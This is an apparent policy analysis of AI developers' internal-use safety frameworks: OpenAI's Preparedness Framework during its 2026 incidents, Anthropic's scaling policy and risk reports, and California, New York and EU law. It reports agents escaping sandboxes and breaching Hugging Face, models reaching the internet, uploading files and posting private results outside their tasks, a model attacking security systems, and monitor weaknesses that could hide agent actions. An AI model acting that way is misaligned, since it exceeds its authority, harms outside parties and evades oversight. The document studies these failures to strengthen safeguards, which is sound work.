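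The two tables give different results for a model that is below every level but can finish 30 of the software tasks. The first table requires nothing before staff let it work in shared code. The second puts that use in Grade 1, which requires a monitor and at least Security Standard 2. If the developer thinks such a model could do serious damage, the first table has a gap. Otherwise, the second table adds requirements for little benefit. The function can't be used to decide between these, because the answer depends on evidence about the model and the work.

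### A model with two ratings

Even a framework without a separate tier can give one model two ratings. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks and level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and one model could do both. Google DeepMind describes these as minimum levels, so such a model needs level 3. Storing one copy at each level would make no sense, because a thief could take the less protected copy.

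The ratings can also come from separate documents. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework together describe its practices, but that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore cross a threshold in one document and stay below the corresponding threshold in the other. The definitions can reasonably differ because each document can have its own purpose, but staff need to know that a low rating in one does not cancel a higher rating in the other.

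When a model falls under more than one level or grade, the developer should apply the highest safeguard required if the safeguards form a scale, and all of them if they do not, as with a staff log and a monitor for sabotage. The extended-level design needs this rule whenever a model reaches levels in several domains. The separate-tier design needs it more often, because most strong models will have an internal grade as well as several levels.

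### A tier with weaker security than the level

Under the second table, staff who use a Cyber Level 3 model to fix bugs on the company's website are in Grade 1. Cyber Level 3 requires Security Standard 3, but Grade 1 requires only Security Standard 2. An engineer who reads only the internal rules might copy the weights to a server that meets the lower standard. This would break the rules, because the sample tier says that duties from other sections also apply, but the tier makes the mistake easy to make.

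That sentence doesn't solve a related problem. Suppose a model is below every capability level and two teams use it. One fixes bugs on the website, which is a Grade 1 use, and the other edits the code that monitors agents, which is a Grade 2 use. The tier sets security separately for each use, so the first team may keep its copy under Security Standard 2 while the second must keep the same weights under Security Standard 3. The stricter standard does little to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief can target the first team's copy instead.

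The drafter should therefore attach the security standard to the model and the other safeguards to the use. The simpler of two ways to do this is to give every copy of the model the highest security standard that any use requires. But then one team's risky project raises security costs for everyone who works with the model, and colleagues may press that team to describe its project as less risky than it is.

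The other way is to look at why a use is in Grade 2. If the model can finish at least ten of the research tasks, its weights are valuable to a thief, and better security makes sense for every copy. If the model will be able to change monitoring code, the danger comes from its access, which doesn't make its weights more useful to a thief. The drafter could base the security standard on test results alone and the misalignment safeguards on both test results and access. Someone could still tamper with the weights of a model that edits monitoring code, so the Grade 2 duties could include a check that staff are running the approved version.

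Security upgrades also need to come earlier than other upgrades. Staff can stop using a model until they have a better monitor, but they can't recover stolen weights by improving security afterwards. Anthropic partly accounted for this in Version 2.2 by aiming to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or come close to it, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That checkpoint was well before AI R&D-4. A drafter could similarly require Security Standard 3 once a model can finish eight of the research tasks, before it reaches the ten that lead to Grade 2.

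### Writing the stricter-requirement rule

"The stricter requirement governs" is a sensible principle, but it is too short to use as a rule. The following version is invented:

> The developer must keep every copy of a model's weights under the highest security standard that any capability level or internal grade sets for that model. Staff must also meet every other duty that applies to a use, and if one duty has two deadlines, the earlier one applies. An exception changes only the requirement it is attached to. Approval under one section does not replace approval under another.

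The first sentence works only if each security standard includes everything in the standard below it. Google DeepMind says its level 3 could include the measures from level 2+ and others, such as preventing any one person from getting access alone. If a developer instead wrote one standard against foreign hackers and another against its own staff, neither would be higher, so the rule could not be applied. The drafter can fix this by rewriting the standards so that one includes the other, or by requiring both.

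The deadline in the second sentence matters when two rows require the same safeguard at different times. For example, one row may require a monitor before external deployment, and another may require it before covered internal use. If only the first row applies, staff can use the model for months without a monitor. If both apply, the monitor has to be ready before covered internal use begins.

The third sentence covers exceptions based on competitors' actions. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures and created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI has a similar exception, but must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These exceptions may be reasonable for outside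 misuse, but should not reduce the safeguards against a developer's own agents. If the same security standard appears in a capability row and in the internal tier, an exception that lowers the row's requirement leaves the tier's requirement in force.

The fourth sentence is needed because security and deployment approvals cover different risks. The head of security may be satisfied that nobody can steal a model but not have considered whether it will sabotage the code it edits. Requiring two signatures takes some time, and a small developer may have one person sign both, but the record should still show which risk each signature covers.

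Applying every requirement can be expensive. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security. If a use falls under two rules that each require a monitor, the developer shouldn't have to run a second monitor if the first passes the test in each rule. The drafter could say this explicitly, since a team might otherwise build a second monitor unnecessarily or test the first against only the easier rule.

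A tier that takes its security standard from another section of the framework should also set a minimum standard of its own and state that the old standard stays in force until someone approves a replacement. Referring to "the security standard that this framework sets for the model's capability level" prevents the tier from ever naming a weaker standard. But the reference alone gives no protection to a model below every level, and it depends on a part of the framework that may change. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and Anthropic replaced the structure of version 2.2 of its framework after about nine months.

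## How OpenAI's levels held up between July and September 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a partial extended-level design, faced a hard practical test in the summer of 2026. In less than three months, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, one of its models reached the Critical threshold for the first time, and OpenAI twice stopped much of its most advanced training. The High and Critical thresholds determined some, but not most, of the company's decisions during this period.

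### The Hugging Face incident

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose systems held the answers to the test. OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer cyber requests. The unreleased model carried out most of the breach, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It never intended the model for the public, and only a few of its staff used it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

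OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards for a High model only before deployment, and a test run by a few researchers hardly counts as the "large-scale internal deployment" in the framework's cybersecurity row. On the most natural reading, the framework required OpenAI to protect the weights but not to restrain the agents.

OpenAI runs its cyber evaluations on low-refusal versions of its models, which means removing some protections to determine which protections a model needs. The duties that depend on the result apply only after the evaluation.

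OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests by the company indicated its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but no rule requiring staff to use them during an evaluation. A drafter could close this gap by applying the row to "covered internal use", which includes long unattended evaluations. The row should also specify which safeguards stay on during a test, because refusals can defeat the purpose of a cyber evaluation, while monitoring for escape does not.

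Better wording might still have failed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A duty that depends on a model's capability doesn't help if the company underestimates that capability. OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and an alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

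### A model that might be Critical

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

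OpenAI had defined Critical in writing beforehand, and it restricted internal work within a day of suspecting that a model qualified. The restrictions did not depend on a release date. This response is the best evidence in the case for the extended-level design.

Suspicion was enough to start the process, and OpenAI confirmed the rating only on 1 September, after more tests. If the duties had begun only with a confirmed finding, staff could have used Astra under the ordinary rules for another 25 days. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent ones, on which Astra did much better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working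 attacks.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI did exactly what the framework required. It did not halt all development of Astra, but let some training and evaluation continue under the new requirements. This may comply with the framework if those requirements count as the safeguards that OpenAI must specify before development continues, but OpenAI did not explain this in either of its August announcements. On 28 August the company restarted a large training run that it had held back, and four days later it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

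*Path to Astra* describes two routes to severe cyber harm that safeguards for such a model must cover: misuse by malicious people, and harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. OpenAI notes that the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release. A drafter could use almost the same explanation to justify an internal-use requirement in the Critical row.

The same post reports a test in which models' cyber levels did not indicate how likely they were to misbehave, which is a reason not to sort internal uses by cyber level alone. OpenAI's test let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol, the lower-rated model, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Stricter safeguards for Astra still make sense because it could do more damage if it misbehaved, and a capable model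 may also behave well because it recognises a test.

### The "Sol capability" line

By 18 August OpenAI had added rules that its framework did not contain. Until then it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had left out some other runs that used tools. In the new system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

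This last rule is worth copying because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. A drafter should replace "are expected to" with "must" and name someone with the power to stop the work if the team does not.

OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools "for models of Sol capability or higher". This is in effect an internal threshold alongside High and Critical. Since February, OpenAI has deployed models that it treats as High in cybersecurity, and Sol came later, so the threshold probably falls within the High range. Like a separate tier, it has its own obligation and covers training and testing, which customers never see. However, OpenAI does not call it a tier and has not announced an approver or a rule for leaving it.

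The line is easy to apply to a model that is clearly stronger or weaker than Sol. When a model is close to the line, its team has a reason to judge it slightly weaker than Sol, especially on a tight budget, because that would avoid the 20% monitoring overhead. An evaluation that takes 1,000 hours of processor time would need about 200 more for the monitor, though the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Someone outside the team should therefore make the comparison.

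A reference model also goes out of date. By 30 October, OpenAI was describing its monitoring in terms of two other models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, "most workloads" for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex.

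For a model about as capable as Sol, the August rule covered every evaluation with tools, while the October description might cover only most of them. OpenAI may have kept the August rule and added to it, or the press report may have simplified it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the requirement for such a model became stricter or looser. A drafter who uses a reference model should record its scores on named tests and state that a new reference model does not cancel existing duties.

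OpenAI chose a different trigger for its strictest security, which applied to work involving Astra or "cyber models" and to all other cyber-related work. This resembles the separate-tier design, because even a weak model would get the strictest protection if staff used it for a cyber evaluation.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". If "deployment" means public release, that wording excludes the kind of model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had already imposed a broader pause immediately after the breach, stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. The wording of the broader pause would serve drafters better because it refers to what a model can do and reach rather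 than what the company plans to do with it.

The table below lists the main measures from August and September with the trigger for each.

| Measure | Trigger | Did High or Critical determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools | Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| Strictest security | Work with Astra or cyber models, or other cyber-related work | Partly |
| Monitoring of training and evaluations with tools | Model at least as capable as Sol | No |
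| Two-week training pause | The breach and the early evidence about Astra | Partly |
| Eleven-day pause in September | A new containment failure | No |
| Safety documentation, in guidelines | Any frontier reinforcement learning run | No |

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This doesn't show that OpenAI supported a separate tier. "Builds on" suggests that it meant to keep its levels, and it could extend them by adding rows or by writing separate rules for training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk. That is also consistent with both designs.

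### The September pause and a model OpenAI withheld

The new isolation failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the outside chatbot mentioned earlier. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the failure within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

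On OpenAI's account, this response was much better than the one in June, when an alert did not stop the evaluation. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

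No capability finding caused this pause. Neither of the sample designs would have required it either, because the clauses say what staff must do before they use a model but not what they must do after it escapes. A drafter could add this invented sentence to either one:

> If a model gets access that nobody approved, staff must stop every run that relies on the same barrier until the Head of Security confirms in writing that the barrier works.

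This covers only the runs that share the failed barrier, so a minor fault in one project need not stop the whole company.

OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines on 28 September, while the pause continued. Several address problems from July. According to The Next Web, the technical report on the breach found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The guidelines recommend checking training data and penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They also recommend keeping agents' records where nobody can alter them and using a system that alerts a person on duty and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

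The guidelines take effect at a stage of work, so staff would not have to wait for a High or Critical finding to apply them. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, and OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". A company that adopted only these guidelines would have no rule for staff use of the model once training ends.

Some failures involved models that probably fell below the High cyber threshold. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes six earlier incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, from October 2025, a model that was supposed to cite public data could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. OpenAI deployed its first High cyber model four months later. The damage appears to have been slight, and no developer should need a full safety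 case to prevent it. But the upload was outside the model's task, and a rule for High models would probably not have covered it.

In its November post, OpenAI names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it is holding back because it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company doesn't say there which standard the model failed to meet, or whether staff still use it. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may never release the older model.

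As with Mythos Preview, a release trigger may never apply to this model. That matters little if the developer deletes the weights or locks them away, but staff may keep using the model. A developer that withholds a model from the public should therefore make a separate decision about internal use, since the reason for withholding it may apply inside the company too. For example, if a developer withholds a model because the model exceeds its authority, it makes little sense to give that model access to the company's source code.

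### The limits of one company's account

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which also chose when to publish it. Transformer notes that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to disclose another incident, in which its long-running model posted benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI also ran the simulation that suggested its new monitoring would have given a warning more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. Even if the simulation is accurate, it doesn't show whether staff would have acted on the warning, and they had failed to act on earlier ones.

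METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, checked part of the account in a pilot review and found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both designs rely heavily on monitors, so a draft that requires a monitor should also require someone to try to get around it.

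More outside evidence may come from Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

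The timing also makes it difficult to judge from this one case how much the Critical threshold achieved. OpenAI restricted Astra less than a month after the Hugging Face breach, when it had strong reasons to be careful with any model that was good at hacking. It might have slowed Astra even without a framework, and it might have found a possible Critical rating easier to dismiss if there had been no recent breach.

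Neither design would by itself have prevented the containment failures. A safeguard table cannot repair a faulty sandbox, and monitoring is of little use unless people act on the alerts, so someone would still have had to stop the evaluation in June. Under the sample extended-level design, Sol's cyber rating would probably have led to monitoring, but only if the definition of internal use included the evaluation. The unreleased model would have needed either its own test result or a cautious default. The sample tier would also have needed a capability test, unless the run exceeded the limit on agent-hours.

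The levels also depend on the people who assign them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A framework could reduce such uncertainty by naming the office that assesses capabilities and requiring the developer to announce any change to it.

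OpenAI had apparently not published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework by late November. eWeek suggests the bigger test is whether the next version makes the emergency safeguards permanent requirements.

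## Risk reports and legal duties that apply at any capability level

Some duties apply to internal use regardless of what a model can do. A developer may have to assess its internal use every few months because its own policy requires it, or because the law covers any company with enough revenue and a large enough model. Both a separate tier and additions to existing safety levels have to work alongside these duties, which could also fill some of the gaps that the levels leave.

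### Why Anthropic stopped promising fixed safeguards

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to put particular standards in place once a model crossed a threshold, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that promise, citing a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

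This argument is about pausing, so it applies less to safeguards that don't require a pause. For example, a developer can monitor its own agents without falling far behind competitors.

Anthropic's other reason, which matters more to a drafter, is that a specific list of controls for future capabilities proved "overly rigid", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It still uses ASLs to describe its current protections. For the future, it asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and it admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is.

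The policy still contains a table of thresholds, which separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. One of the four rows concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceive people well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects the row to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate how their successors are trained.

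Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and this row resembles the trigger for a separate tier because it depends on reliance and access as well as ability. But it carries few obligations. In its risk reports, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. Code review, monitoring and access restrictions appear in the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

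thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and the main standard is a strong argument. This is fair about the safeguards. It is less fair about the procedures, since an outsider can check whether a report appeared on time and who approved it.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and the threshold for automated AI research changed most. In version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two ordinary years, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in an ordinary year, it grows 81-fold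 (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic also does not consider the second condition met if progress stays constant or slows overall, even if it estimates that progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore depend on its models for most of its research and stay below the threshold because other sources of progress were declining. The exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of capturing the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it makes the threshold a poor trigger for rules about sabotage, because a model that does most of the research can damage that research at any rate of progress.

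### Which unreleased models a risk report covers

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under version 3.0, the report was to cover every public model and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Under version 3.4, it covers an internal model if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. Under both versions, the report always covers internal models that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

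The newer comparison handles gradual increases in risk well. Suppose a developer trains five internal models in a row, each slightly riskier than the last. The rule compares each model with those already reported rather than with the one before it, so the difference grows until one of them qualifies.

The rule names two kinds of risk for internal models, and biological weapons are not among them. It would therefore not by itself cover an unreleased model whose main danger is the advice it could give an employee on such weapons. The rule also depends on what Anthropic determines, and it sets no fixed measure of "significantly".

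Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, not from first use. For example, staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February. If this rule had applied and Anthropic had made its determination that day, the analysis would have been due by 26 March. A determination three weeks later would have moved the deadline to 16 April, after the model's announcement. A drafter who wants a firm date should count from the day staff get access.

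For each covered model, the report must set out:

- the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic must also review the decisions it made between reports to deploy such models internally, explaining how it made each one and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This requirement is worth copying in either design, because an approver who knows that someone will publish a reassessment of the approval in a few months has a reason to record the evidence carefully.

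But a risk report doesn't delay a model's use. Staff may have used the model for months by the time the report appears. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies largely on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

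At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full text of the risk report, and nearly all staff get a version with few redactions. This wide readership provides some protection. Employees can also report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

### The August 2026 report and review before internal deployment

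The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared on 14 August, at the end of the 30 days the policy allows. It describes two models that Anthropic did not plan to release widely. Model 1 resembles Mythos Preview, and Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

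Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models that it never intends to release. Without the risk report, the public might not have known that Model 2 existed.

The report's section on Anthropic's review process before internal deployment is in the chapter on misalignment, shortly before the overall risk assessment. This placement suggests that Anthropic treats the review mainly as a check on what the model itself might do. The first such review was the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

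The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't itself require staff to wait for such a review. It makes a weaker commitment that Anthropic will either keep safeguards as its risk reports describe them or track and report noteworthy changes. It also says Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If the review counts as a safeguard, Anthropic could shorten or drop it and explain this in the next report, up to six months later.

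A drafter can turn the description into a duty with a few sentences in the policy itself. These are invented:

> Staff must not begin covered internal use of a new model until the Alignment Team has reviewed it and the Chief Safety Officer has accepted the result in writing. The next risk report must list every review, with how long it took, what it found, and any serious behaviour it missed that appeared later.

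The last item matters because of what the review of Mythos Preview missed. A record of what reviews missed across several models would show whether one day is enough for a review.

The rest of the chapter shows how to assess internal use without first assigning a level. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It then divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, showing up in many situations, or appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the company estimates how likely it is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm safeguards would prevent. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, because testing and everyday use would probably have revealed it.

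The first claim supports many of the others. Anthropic acknowledges this, and thezvi agrees that much of the argument would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. He especially doubts that monitoring would reveal a serious problem. During Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. The objection is strong because it concerns an actual failure to notice, although Anthropic may monitor everyday staff use better than it monitored those tests.

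Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in this report, although no model had crossed a new threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating and that the change reflected uncertainty after recent incidents. An advantage of periodic assessment is that a developer can revise its view of the risk when it learns something about its safeguards, whereas a capability level changes only when a model does.

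The same article's headline refers to another advantage. The contractors were neither customers nor ordinary staff, so a rule for either group could easily have missed them. The report also disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much more than it had to.

Outside reviews have varied in depth. For the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could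 have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. thezvi summarises their verdict as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and is also significantly redacted. The trust may request one in other cases but did not for the August report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. Such a review may catch omissions that no human has time to look for, but it can't replace an independent reader when the question is whether to trust the company's models.

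### What California, New York and the European Union require

Anthropic can change its risk reports whenever it likes. The legal duties are narrower in some respects, but the company cannot remove them.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It must also describe how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or to use it "extensively internally".

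The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn things that the public does not.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the transparency reports it requires for new models do not apply to a model that stays inside the company. The framework and summary requirements do cover internal use, and so can the duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

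New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, so a developer can probably use much the same framework for both. Its reporting period for incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. A developer that operates in both states should write the shorter period into its procedures, so that an engineer responding to an escaped agent doesn't have to work out which state's deadline applies.

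In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release.

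Before a model enters the European market, its developer must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, the Code's main document for a particular model. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. That covers some of the most important internal uses. But the AI Office would receive the description of a model like Mythos Preview only after the first weeks of use, and the developer of a model like Model 2 might never have to submit one.

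The Act is ambiguous about models that never reach the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A cautious developer would assume the duties apply, though a lawyer could defend the view that a company does not become a "provider" of a model it has never offered to anyone.

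| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to SB 53 | More than 10^25 operations |
| Main rule on internal use | Framework and regular summaries | Similar to SB 53 | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; past and expected uses in the Model Report |
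| Main uncertainty | What counts as "extensive" internal use | Same | Whether a model that never reaches the market is covered |

None of these laws sets its own capability threshold for internal use. California leaves developers to define thresholds in their frameworks, and they may use several tiers. Developers there may therefore lawfully create a separate tier for internal use or add to their existing safety levels, as long as the framework covers everything on the state's list.

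A trigger based on training compute can miss the small models that monitor agents, since they may have taken far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The duty to manage risk from the larger models would partly cover these monitors, because they are among the larger models' safeguards. A drafter should say so explicitly.

### Gaps in the laws

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the January 2026 paper mentioned earlier, found three ways internal systems could escape the oversight that lawmakers intended. A rule's scope may be ambiguous, an assessment may capture only one point in time, and regulators may lack the information to notice a problem.

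SB 53's phrase "extensively internally" is an example of the first gap. It raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's "large-scale", because the law gives no number of users, agents or hours. A developer could decide that a three-person team with a very capable agent is not using it extensively. It would help if the framework stated that any covered internal use, as defined earlier, counts as extensive. Staff would then have a test they can apply, and the developer would have to comply with its own wording.

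The second gap affects the EU's Model Report more than California's summaries. A report written before release describes one version of a model and one plan for using it, and both may soon change. The Code requires updates, at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. California's quarterly summaries reduce the gap further, but an agent may still get access to training code the day after one goes out, nearly three months before the next.

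California's summaries only partly address the lack of information. Officials learn from them that a risk exists, but the developer writes them, and the office cannot check them because it has no access to the model or its logs. The duty also covers "any assessment", so a developer that carries out few assessments will have little to summarise. A framework can prevent this by specifying in advance which uses must be assessed and when.

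Maheshwari and colleagues argue for risk reports devoted to internal use. Such a report doesn't need a release to trigger it, and it should cover different information from a release document, which describes what a customer could do with the model. Officials reading about internal use need to know what the model could access, how much of its work people reviewed, and what the monitors caught.

An internal-use report could include a short table with one row for each model and columns for access, agent-hours, the share of actions that people or monitors checked, and incidents. Companies probably keep records of access and agent-hours anyway. The share of checked actions is harder to measure, but a company that can't estimate it has found an important gap in its monitoring.

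### Calvin's charge against Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic states in a footnote to both versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks. In a list of criticisms quoted by thezvi, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

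Calvin's charge depends on the word "binding". SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so a framework that omitted the subject would break the law. But a description can satisfy that requirement without restricting anyone. For example, "We periodically assess risks from internal use" describes an approach, and a company could comply with it while staff gave an untested model access to everything. A reader can test the charge against a given framework by looking for a sentence that would require someone at the company to stop or wait.

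In a long reply to Calvin, summarized by thezvi, Dario Amodei defends the compliance framework and the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. This defense does not dispute Calvin's description. Amodei also lists costly steps that Anthropic took for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying the general release of Mythos-class models from February until June. He says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

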